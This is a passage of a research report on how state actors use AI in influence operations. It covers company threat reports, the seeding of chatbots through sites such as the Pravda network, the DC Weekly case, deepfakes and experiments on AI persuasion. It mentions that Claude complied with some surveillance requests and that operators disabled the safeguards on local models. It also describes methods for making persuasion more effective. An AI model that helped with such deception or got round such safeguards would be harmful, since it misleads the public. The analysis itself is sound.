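| People linked to the MEK | Profiling, impersonation and AI-made spokespeople | 2 |
| Kenyan political campaign | Batches of 50 posts made to look spontaneous | 1 |

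The amount an operation published did not determine how many people it reached. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified got little visible engagement. The operation in the Central African Republic rated highest because it had a radio station, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded. As with the Iranian prayer app, the operators had a channel that people already used. In the ninth case, four people used Claude to write for Russian state media, which also had its own audience.

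OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community that ChatGPT users in Russia promoted with generated posts. Of 36 sampled articles on its website, 34 were copied from elsewhere, and one person listed as a migration expert was a food scientist. The operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but typical posts got few views. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* also found the operation's reach modest and reported that the UN children's agency, UNICEF, denied being a partner. The Council considered the institution the operators had built more notable than its audience.

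In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two later operations that reached further, one Russian and one Iranian, which used invented journalists and a fake research centre. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence*, OpenAI rated them 4 and 5, and they were the first high-impact campaigns the company had reported. However, OpenAI had already given a 4 to a Chinese-origin operation that placed long articles in Latin American media, perhaps partly by paying for them.

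The Russian centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that it hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was their original work. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as creating fake leaked documents. AI therefore seems to have made the operation cheaper to run, while the unsuspecting researchers supplied much of its credibility.

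Operators also use chatbots for office work. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian team used ChatGPT to write updates for its bosses, and that these updates helped connect Russia to campaigns that investigators had not previously attributed to it. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports on covert operations. The chatbot refused to help the same user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also asked for work reports and for code to log in to several platforms automatically.

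Leaked internal reports are valuable evidence because their writers never expected outsiders to read them. But an employee telling a boss how well a campaign went has much the same motive to exaggerate as a company pitching to a client.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that influence operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used Google's Gemini models mainly for research, writing and adapting material to local audiences. Google had not found the generated content in circulation, and judged that none of these attempts had produced a breakthrough. On the open internet, it found that a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, had apparently cloned the voices of real journalists. In its annual security report for 2025, Microsoft counted more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content in July of that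 year, more than double the figure for July 2024. Better detection could account for some of that rise.

### What the companies could not see

Anthropic writes that it cannot see what happens after an operation goes live. It also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common a technique is. Some cases began with outside tips, including one from OpenAI about the Kenyan campaign, so they partly reflect where other investigators were looking. The companies also benefit from appearing vigilant, although Anthropic admitted that Claude complied with some surveillance requests over many sessions.

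The largest gap concerns operators who run a model on their own computers. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had combined freely downloadable Chinese models with AI agents, programs that can operate other software on their own. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts and filled them with false posts, with very little human involvement. In most cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards.

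Anonymous US officials and named researchers described the campaigns as crude. But no AI company would have had a record of the prompts. A government preparing a secret attack has an especially strong reason to avoid an American company's chatbot, since asking it to write surrender messages for a specific future date would reveal the plan. AI companies' reports are therefore least likely to include the operations that matter most at the start of a war.

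Evidence from an actual war is limited. During the 2026 war with Iran, one of the Iranian groups that Anthropic caught wrote messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guard spokesperson and attributed false claims to American research institutions. Its network's manuals included early-warning procedures and schedules for amplifying content. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) concluded that AI had almost certainly improved Iran's influence capabilities without fundamentally changing its strategy. Because Iran was the country under attack, this evidence is more relevant to reacting to a war than to starting one.

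### Russian fakes and sites written for chatbots

Fakes resembling the 2022 deepfake of Zelensky have continued to appear during Russia's war in Ukraine. In August 2026, deepfakes circulated of Ukrainian lawmakers urging surrender, and in November, AI-made videos falsely presented towns as captured by Russian forces. Like the Zelensky deepfake, a fake video of a town's capture could do more damage early in an invasion, when a garrison may not know what has happened 30 kilometres away.

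Some operators now write for AI systems as well as for people. Many chatbots search the web before answering and may repeat false claims they find there. Developers also train models on text from the web, so a claim that appears on thousands of pages could influence a model. Training takes months, so when a war has just begun, operators can influence chatbots' answers about it only through web search.

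The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A study later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found that only about 5 percent of answers repeated false claims and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, mostly when better sources were scarce. The results probably differ in part because NewsGuard included prompts from imagined users who wanted disinformation. Both tests used models that are now old.

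The study's numbers are reassuring, but its explanation is worrying for the opening phase of a conflict. If chatbots repeat planted claims mainly when they can find little else on a topic, the danger is greatest in the first hours of an attack. An attacker who knows the date could prepare pages containing such claims in advance.

Current products still make this mistake. On 20 October 2026, a likely AI-made video falsely accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate, of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations) links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. This single episode doesn't show how often the tools make such errors. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported concern that US rivals might deliberately try to influence chatbots.

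*Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a non-Russian example, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy. A marketing firm with the Israeli government as its client invented the institute and presented it as an American think tank. In little more than a week it put out over 100 unsigned reports, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. AI makes it easy to publish that many reports. Showing that the effort worked would require comparing the assistants' answers before and after the reports were published.

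### More output, uncertain influence

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), a review of how AI is changing influence operations, concludes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion. The company reports strongly support the first point. One man in rural Bangladesh generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, and scheduled videos a month ahead.

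The second half is harder to assess, because AI companies do not measure opinion and would find it difficult. Low engagement is still informative, because people can't be persuaded by a post that never reaches them, whether directly or through a news report or a chatbot. Most of the material Anthropic found had little or no real audience.

Changing opinions may also be the wrong test of whether an influence operation works. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a study in which Linvill, Patrick Warren and colleagues at Clemson University followed Storm-1516's invented stories about Zelensky from social media into Google searches. The researchers think Russian operations mostly try to change what people talk about. That would be useful on the first day of a war, when a government needs the public to hear its instructions. Searches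 measure attention better than views do, because people have to be curious enough to type the words, but many may be checking whether the story is false.

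## Measurements and simulations of speed and volume

Operators rarely reveal how long their work takes, so researchers mostly infer AI's effect on speed from how much a campaign publishes. The most useful case is a Russian-linked website whose daily output more than doubled after it switched in September 2023 from copying articles to having a language model rewrite them. Other comparisons are weaker. The two simulations below test whether AI can run parts of a campaign, but they don't measure how much time it saves.

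### DC Weekly before and after its language model

DC Weekly posed as an American news site and used fictitious journalists. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. The site helped pass off more than a dozen made-up stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, as ordinary journalism. Members of the US Congress repeated one, which claimed Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Most of the site's other articles were probably there to make it look real.

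In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly every post before the exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere, now mostly by Fox News and Russian state media. One article included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

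After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before the slowdown as their baseline to avoid inflating the estimate.

AI may not have caused all of the increase. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else inside the operation could have changed at the same time. Hamas also attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which gave news sites more to publish. Copying an article takes very little time, and a simple script could have copied thousands, so some of the growth may have come from automating the choice and posting of articles. Fragments that the model left in the text show that the operators also used AI to score stories for importance.

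The operators could use a wider range of sources because the model rewrote articles for them. It could translate a Russian report or add a cynical tone to a mainstream one, so they no longer needed articles that already had the right slant.

Wack and colleagues tried to measure this breadth with entropy. They used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. An article on a single topic has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as the mix becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, so the typical article mixed more topics, but this does not show that the site covered more of them. A site with one single-topic article on each of the 28 topics would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence of breadth. A separate classifier also found much more content about guns and crime in October than in June, even after the researchers accounted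 for mentions of Ukraine and Israel.

To check whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published in each period. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. With so few articles, one unusually good or bad article could have affected the result. The older articles were copied from other outlets, largely The Gateway Pundit and RT, so the test does not compare the AI's versions with anything the operation's staff wrote.

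### Debate nights in 2016 and 2024

In *Amplification to Synthesis*, Cho and Yoon (2026) looked for a broader change by comparing Twitter posts from the days of two US presidential debates, one in 2016 and one in 2024. Both samples cover the same seven hours of the day.

| Measure | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the sample | 1,063 | 132,923 |
| Original posts | 59% | 93% |
| Retweets | 40% | 0.01% |
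| Average word overlap between posts on the same topic | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Posts with the same time stamp as another post | 91% | 8% |

Word overlap is the number of distinct words two posts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A score of 1 means the posts use the same words. Cho and Yoon interpret the drop in overlap as a shift from repeating messages to generating new ones, which would fit the use of generative AI, but they stress that they have not shown AI was the cause.

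The samples are too different to support even the first part of that reading. The 2016 posts came from accounts that Twitter had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts. The 2024 posts came from a general collection about the election, so ordinary people and news outlets presumably wrote many of them. One group of 1,372 posts was about Taylor Swift endorsing Kamala Harris, which many people had reason to mention that night.

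One retweet in 10,000 posts is implausibly low for a debate night, so whoever collected the 2024 data probably left retweets out. Leaving them out would also explain much of the fall in word overlap, because a retweet repeats the original exactly.

The timing result may come from the data format. The public file of 2016 tweets appears to give times only to the minute, while the 2024 data include seconds. If 1,063 posts fell at random over the 429 minutes, about 92 percent would share a minute with another post, but only about 4 percent would share a second. Cho and Yoon's figures, 91 and 8 percent, are close to both. (The 8 percent comes from a random sample of 1,063 of the 2024 posts.)

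Within a single topic in 2024, up to 26 posts appeared in the same second, which suggests some kind of automation. News organisations also schedule posts, however, so the automated posts may not have come from influence operations. To learn how influence operations changed, researchers would need posts from accounts attributed to such operations in both periods.

### Twenty-six YouTube channels

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* describes 26 channels in English and Russian that posed as news outlets. The channels used AI for scripts, voices and pictures, and five had AI-made presenters at digital news desks. They mixed real news with invented events. On 2 January 2026, for example, one falsely reported that Russia had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine.

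The channels had almost two million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion views over their lifetimes. Those views cannot all be attributed to AI. The oldest channel dates from 2007, and DFRLab thinks several older channels were repurposed in 2025, so the total may include views of earlier videos on other subjects. One channel had more than a billion views, over half the total, and the smallest channel had 13 subscribers.

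This uneven reach matters less to the producers when each video costs very little, because a few popular videos can pay for the many that few people watch. Nobody has identified the people behind the network. YouTube ran advertisements on the videos, and several channels switched together from covering Armenia and Azerbaijan to covering Ukraine. Some later switched to Iran, as if testing which conflicts drew viewers. This fits a business at least as well as a government. But a government that bought or hacked such a channel before an attack would get an audience already used to watching it for war news.

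*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) found that AI had similarly made well-documented state-backed operations faster and larger, but that the quality of their AI content remained low. Graphika, which published the research, quotes Sadek's description of "maybe one individual pressing buttons" to create all the content. Better models have probably improved the quality since, but a better video does not guarantee more viewers.

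### Simulated personas and a simulated public

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Lukasz Olejnik tested whether downloadable models small enough to run on a powerful home computer can stay in character. He wrote eight political personas, such as an empathetic moderate and a sarcastic far-right user, and had four models answer posts from 180 threads on a Reddit debating forum. In half of the 11,520 replies, the models had to respond to a strong counter-argument.

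A language model scored the replies, which averaged a little above 4 out of 5 for matching the persona. The models that wrote the replies never refused. When far-left and far-right personas faced a counter-argument, the share of their replies that were extreme rose from 42–64 percent, depending on the model, to 69–85 percent.

No person read the replies to see whether they were convincing, and no platform tried to remove them. One of the four models also served as the judge, but it gave its own replies the lowest persona scores, so it does not seem to have favoured itself. Each reply stood alone, so the test does not show that a persona would remain consistent through weeks of conversation. The experiment is good evidence that one person could automate this kind of writing in 2025, but Olejnik did not report how many replies the system could write in an hour or what they cost.

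*IO Factory* simulates a whole campaign, from studying the audience to adjusting the message. The main tests had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 AI operators on an invented social network, with language models choosing each one's actions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared every run with a matching run without operators.

The operators raised the civilians' average trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each on a scale from 0 to 10. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34.

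These shifts depend heavily on how the researchers set up the simulation. When a civilian encountered a post, a language model rated how persuasive it was. A fixed rule then multiplied that rating by the civilian's trust in the source and several other numbers to decide how far the civilian's opinion moved, so enough persuasive posts were bound to change opinions. Real people might resist a campaign for Russia more or less than one for edible insects, so the two identical results may reflect the rule more than how people behave. The researchers say that the results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

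The simulation also cannot show what AI adds, because the researchers compared AI operators with no operators instead of with human ones. They used one operator for every ten civilians, far more than a real campaign could staff on a national scale without automation. They left platform moderation, counter-campaigns and prebunking (warning people in advance) to future work. The simulation's time steps do not correspond to hours. A simulation of the first day of a war would need a realistic clock, a flood of genuine news and a government trying to correct false claims.

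A larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators shows that the software can handle that many agents, but not that as many fake accounts would survive on a real platform.

### How much a head start is worth

Publishing sooner helps an operator if more people see a false claim before a correction reaches them. Suppose that the rate at which a post gains views halves every *h* minutes. The share of its eventual views that it has already received after *t* minutes is then:

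1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If *h* is 80 minutes, a correction after 30 minutes misses about 23 percent of the views. After two hours it misses 65 percent, and after eight hours 98 percent.

The 80-minute figure was measured on ordinary posts. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) tracked about 5,000 tweets and found that the median tweet received half of its first-day views within 79.5 minutes. The mean was 132 minutes, because some tweets took much longer. Most tweets in the study had very small audiences.

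Misleading posts that attract attention seem to last longer. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* that X posts with a visible Community Note, a correction that users write and rate, took 6.25 hours on average to reach half the reposts they would get in 36 hours. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024) found in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* that about half of retweets came within five hours. Both studies measured reposts rather than views, but six hours is probably a better guess than 80 minutes for a fake that is spreading widely.

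| Correction appears after | Views missed if *h* is 80 minutes | Views missed if *h* is 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 23% | 6% |
| 2 hours | 65% | 21% |
| 8 hours | 98% | 60% |
| 18 hours | Over 99% | 88% |

The last row is realistic for X, where Chuai and colleagues found that the median helpful note appeared 18.1 hours after the post.

Real audiences do not shrink as smoothly as the formula assumes. Pfeffer and colleagues found that views come very quickly at first and then decline slowly. Renault and colleagues found that 80 percent of retweets came within 16 hours, whereas a constant five-hour half-life would give 89 percent. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) found a roughly exponential decline in another dataset, but over several days. The decline is even slower on YouTube, where *Whose Advantage?* (2022) reports that videos rarely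 stopped gaining views even near the end of a 120-day study, long after people had stopped tweeting about them.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that a note reduced a post's later views by 13.5 percent and its total views by 5.5 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that about 41 percent of the views would have come after the note. In the simple example, with an 80-minute half-life and notes that take most of a day, almost none would have, so the example exaggerates how quickly the audience for a viral falsehood disappears.

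The example also assumes that every later viewer reads and believes the correction, and it ignores copies. A new version of a false video reaches a new audience and may need a new note. AI makes new versions easy to produce, so an operator can keep a claim circulating after readers have corrected the first post.

If investigators can disprove a claim three hours after an air strike, once they have matched genuine footage to the site, a team that needs an hour to make a fake has two hours before the correction, while a team that needs ten minutes has two hours and 50 minutes. With an 80-minute half-life, the faster team reaches 77 percent of its audience before the correction instead of 65 percent. With a six-hour half-life, it reaches 28 percent instead of 21 percent. Either gain is useful but modest, and it disappears if investigators start work only when they see the fake, because an earlier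 fake then gets an earlier correction.

Being first may bring a larger benefit that the formula leaves out, because editors looking for pictures may use whatever is available, as several did with the fake video of Evin prison.

Defenders can also use AI to write corrections faster, but writing is not their main delay. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) reports that 99.3 percent of posts that received notes had a correcting comment within two hours. These comments are an imperfect signal, because 79 percent of the posts without notes also had one. Still, someone had usually objected long before X displayed a note.

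X shows a note only after users who tend to disagree with each other have rated it helpful. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that the number of submitted notes rose 59 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell 35 percent. Total ratings therefore grew by only about 3 percent. Thousands more notes at the start of a war would not help much if the same number of people had to rate them all.

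### Remaining bottlenecks

AI has largely removed the delay in drafting and translating text, as DC Weekly's rewritten articles show. It has done much the same for short videos. It can also produce many variations on a message, although the evidence for this comes more from tests such as Olejnik's than from measurements of real campaigns. An operation still needs several things that a text or video generator cannot supply:

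- **Accounts with followers.** In 2023, CyberScoop quoted a researcher who had found at most a handful of views per post for articles from Russia's Doppelgänger campaign, despite the number of accounts sharing them. AI agents can open accounts and keep them active, but building a real following usually takes months. Buying or stealing an established account is quicker.
- **Hacked channels.** If hackers need 30 days to break into an app and three days to write their messages, a model that writes instantly cuts the total from 33 days to 30. AI that finds software flaws could save much more time, but none of the studies above tested that.
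- **Foreknowledge.** A model cannot tell an outsider the date of a secret attack, although it helps a team that learns of the attack from the news to catch up.
- **Attention.** People do not gain hours in the day because there is more to watch, so ten times as many posts may simply mean fewer views for each. The first hours of a war are a partial exception, because demand for news then outruns the supply.

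## Experiments on persuasion and on targeting with personal data

Unlike case histories, experiments can isolate the effect of a message, because researchers choose at random who sees it. The largest trials, from 2025 and 2026, found that a conversation with an AI model can move political opinions by several points and lead people to sign petitions. Giving the model personal data about the person it is talking to has added little to its persuasive effect. Experiments about real wars are smaller, and none of the trials asked people to take a serious risk.

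### On the day of the invasion

*The causes and consequences of public misperceptions* (Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian, 2026) reports two survey experiments, one run on 24 February 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine, and one from February 2024. The experiments randomly varied who saw false Russian justifications for the war and who saw fact-checks by American political leaders. Some, but not all, of the false claims reduced support for sanctions against Russia and for military aid to Ukraine. Claims that stirred strong emotions were particularly likely to have an effect.

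The date of the first survey makes this the closest experiment to the opening phase of a war, and it studied an audience that mattered to Russia. But the researchers showed people the claims, so the results measure the effect of reading a claim, not how many people would have come across it. Some people in the comparison group had probably heard the same claims on the news that day, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Several things would also have to happen before lower questionnaire scores led a government to withhold weapons.

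*Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* found that corrections made people less likely to believe false claims about the war but did not change their views of it. A government that disproves an invader's pretext may therefore correct people's beliefs without increasing their support for the country under attack.

Wang and Hsu, in *The enemy behind the scenes*, surveyed people in China twice, starting at the beginning of the same war. They found evidence that Chinese propaganda about the involvement of the United States, China's main adversary, had increased support for Russia's war. This evidence is observational. People who already distrusted the United States may have chosen to watch more state media, and surveying them twice only partly deals with that problem.

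### Fake fact-checks in wartime Russia

Between 26 September and 2 October 2023, researchers tested the fake fact-checking format of the Telegram channel War on Fakes in an online experiment with 2,949 people in Russia.

All participants read a news story, either favouring the government or criticising it, about a Russian missile attack in Ukraine or about inflation in Russia. The story seemed to come from a neutrally named Telegram channel, "Our Town". Some participants then read a second post that dismissed the story as disinformation. The pro-government versions of this post imitated War on Fakes, with pictures and links as supposed evidence. The versions critical of the government imitated an independent Russian fact-checker.

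Both kinds of fact-check lowered the original story's credibility, by an average of 0.25 points on a four-point scale. The pro-government post about the missile attack lowered it by 0.47 points, about twice as much as the next most effective post. The researchers suggest that this post appealed to national pride. However, they used only one post of each type, so this one may have been better written.

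Reading both a story and a fact-check also made the government's critics less sure who was responsible for the war. An operator can benefit from this doubt without persuading anyone of its own version, because people who can't decide who fired a missile have less reason to protest about it.

The experiment took place 19 months into the war, when most Russians had long since heard both sides' arguments. On the first day people would have known less, so a confident denial might have been more persuasive. The participants were also younger, better educated and more urban than the Russian population, and more than 62 percent said they supported Putin. Some may have been hiding their real views, but random assignment should have spread them evenly across the groups.

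### Doubt about real video

In *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023), Twomey, Ching and colleagues analysed 1,231 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine. Users wrongly called real material a deepfake in 60 tweets and correctly identified a deepfake in only 11. Many of the false accusations concerned a genuine video of Putin in which his hand seemed to pass through a microphone. A flaw in the video file caused this effect, but some users took it as proof that he was ill or in hiding.

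These numbers don't measure how common such doubt was. Twomey and colleagues searched for tweets containing the word "deepfake", so they found people who were already thinking about fakes and missed people who watched a real video and believed it. They also left out tweets in Ukrainian and Russian.

A survey from Sudan gives a better idea of how far doubt can spread. Early in the civil war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that any video of him was fake. Mohamed cites a survey by the Sudanese outlet Beam Reports in which, of the 378 people who had since seen a video of him, just over half believed it was real and 47 percent distrusted it or were unsure. But many of these respondents may have wanted him dead, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had never heard of deepfakes.

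Experiments come closer to showing that fakes cause doubt. In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2025) gave 951 people in Germany a real or fake recording, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. In all three formats, people who learned that their recording was fake then rated media as less credible. People who received a real recording did not lower their ratings, but they too lost some confidence in their ability to spot a fake.

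Just hearing about AI can have a similar effect. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 897 Canadian adults. Watching short videos about what AI tools can create made people more likely to call online news false but no better at telling false news from true.

A fake that investigators expose within hours can therefore still help its makers, because some people will be slower to believe the next real video of a bombed hospital. But these experiments measured credibility ratings and do not show how long the doubt lasts or whether it would lead someone to ignore a genuine air-raid warning.

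### When people know that a video is fake

A deepfake can also influence viewers who know it is fake. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone admitting guilt. Warning people beforehand that the particular video was fake weakened its effect but did not remove it. Even people who said they believed the warning were more inclined to think the person guilty.

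A video like the one in which a Pakistani general seemed to admit losing two jets might therefore leave an impression even after fact-checkers expose it. But the impression may be brief. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which negative feelings about the politicians in fake videos had largely faded by the end of a week. Fading that quickly would limit the harm to a politician whose election is months away, but it would help much less if a garrison had to decide that night whether to fight.

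A fake can be convincing without AI. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false claims as text, AI-generated material or video. For claims about Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014, the format made no difference to credibility. For claims about the invasion of Ukraine, video was more credible than text or still images, and Hameleers and van der Meer conclude that video taken out of context can serve as plausible evidence. This fits the fact-checks from June 2025, most of which dealt with old or mislabelled footage. In other experiments covered by the review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, people found deepfakes more vivid and credible than text or text with a photo. An operator with suitable real footage may gain little from making a deepfake, but no such footage exists for some claims, such as a president's surrender.

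### Conversations with AI

In most early experiments on AI persuasion, people read a single text. For example, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that messages written by language models changed attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax. Researchers have since turned to conversations, in which the model can answer objections.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest trials, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model that tried to change their minds, and rated the statement again. In the average condition, they moved about 9.4 points towards the model's position compared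 with a control group.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 percent, more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained.

Models persuaded people mainly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to provide information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models that made more claims also tended to make more false ones. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

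When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself does not seem to have helped. A covert operator could therefore be just as persuasive with many accurate but one-sided claims, and fact-checkers would have less to expose.

The operator would not need a large model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, similar to the effect of one version of GPT-4o. Operators who run models on their own computers could use the same method.

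The effects were smaller when the subject was a presidential election. In a Nature study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate moved more than those who already agreed. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

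Most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump before they spoke to a chatbot. Lin's team found double-digit effects in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs, a subject few people there had thought about much. Similarly, in a war, a distant public that knows little about either country is probably easier to persuade than people whose own city is under attack.

### AI against expert persuaders

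Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders, using a similar before-and-after rating. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose their topics and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
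| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short replies at a human pace, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

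Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was giving them false information. Whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation. Their inability to tell would help an operator most during the first hours of a war.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less at the start of a war than in an election campaign.

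### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

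The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Instructing the AI to provide information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing opinions but the least effective of the eight for getting signatures. The AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mainly among those who did not. An attacker might therefore get more soldiers to leave by encouraging those who already want to than by arguing with loyal ones.

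In the trials against expert persuaders, AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a fundraising firm. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

All these actions were easy and safe. The petition experiments included one task that took some effort, in which people could click up to 100 times to raise money for a cause. The AI increased the number of clicks by only 2.3, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. One clicking task is slim evidence that persuasion weakens as actions become harder or riskier, but it very likely does. A soldier who deserts risks prison or death, and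 his family may suffer too.

### Does personal data make a message more persuasive?

Trials have produced conflicting results on whether a message written with personal data works better than a single good message for everyone, partly because the researchers made different comparisons.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 debated people, sometimes with personal data about its opponent. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that GPT-4 with demographic data outperformed human debaters. But a comparison with people does not separate the effect of the data from the model's skill, so researchers also need to compare the same model with and without the data.

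Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization in their 2025 trials. They gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also covered age, gender, party and similar details. Personal data made the models 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and none of the methods added more than 1 point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that microtargeted messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

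| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* | GPT-4 with personal data and human debaters | GPT-4 was more persuasive |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | AI conversations with and without personal data | Gain of 0.43 points |
| Argyle and colleagues | Microtargeted and generic AI messages | No clear gain |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) | Personalised and generic donation appeals | Higher donations in one study, but not in the other |

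Personal data also has less room to improve a message that already offers two dozen facts than a bland appeal. People reveal their concerns in conversation, so a model without any data can still adapt to them. The gain of 0.43 points is therefore what advance data adds to what the model learns by talking. A single alert gives the model no chance to learn, so advance data could matter more there, although Argyle and colleagues' result is not encouraging for an operator.

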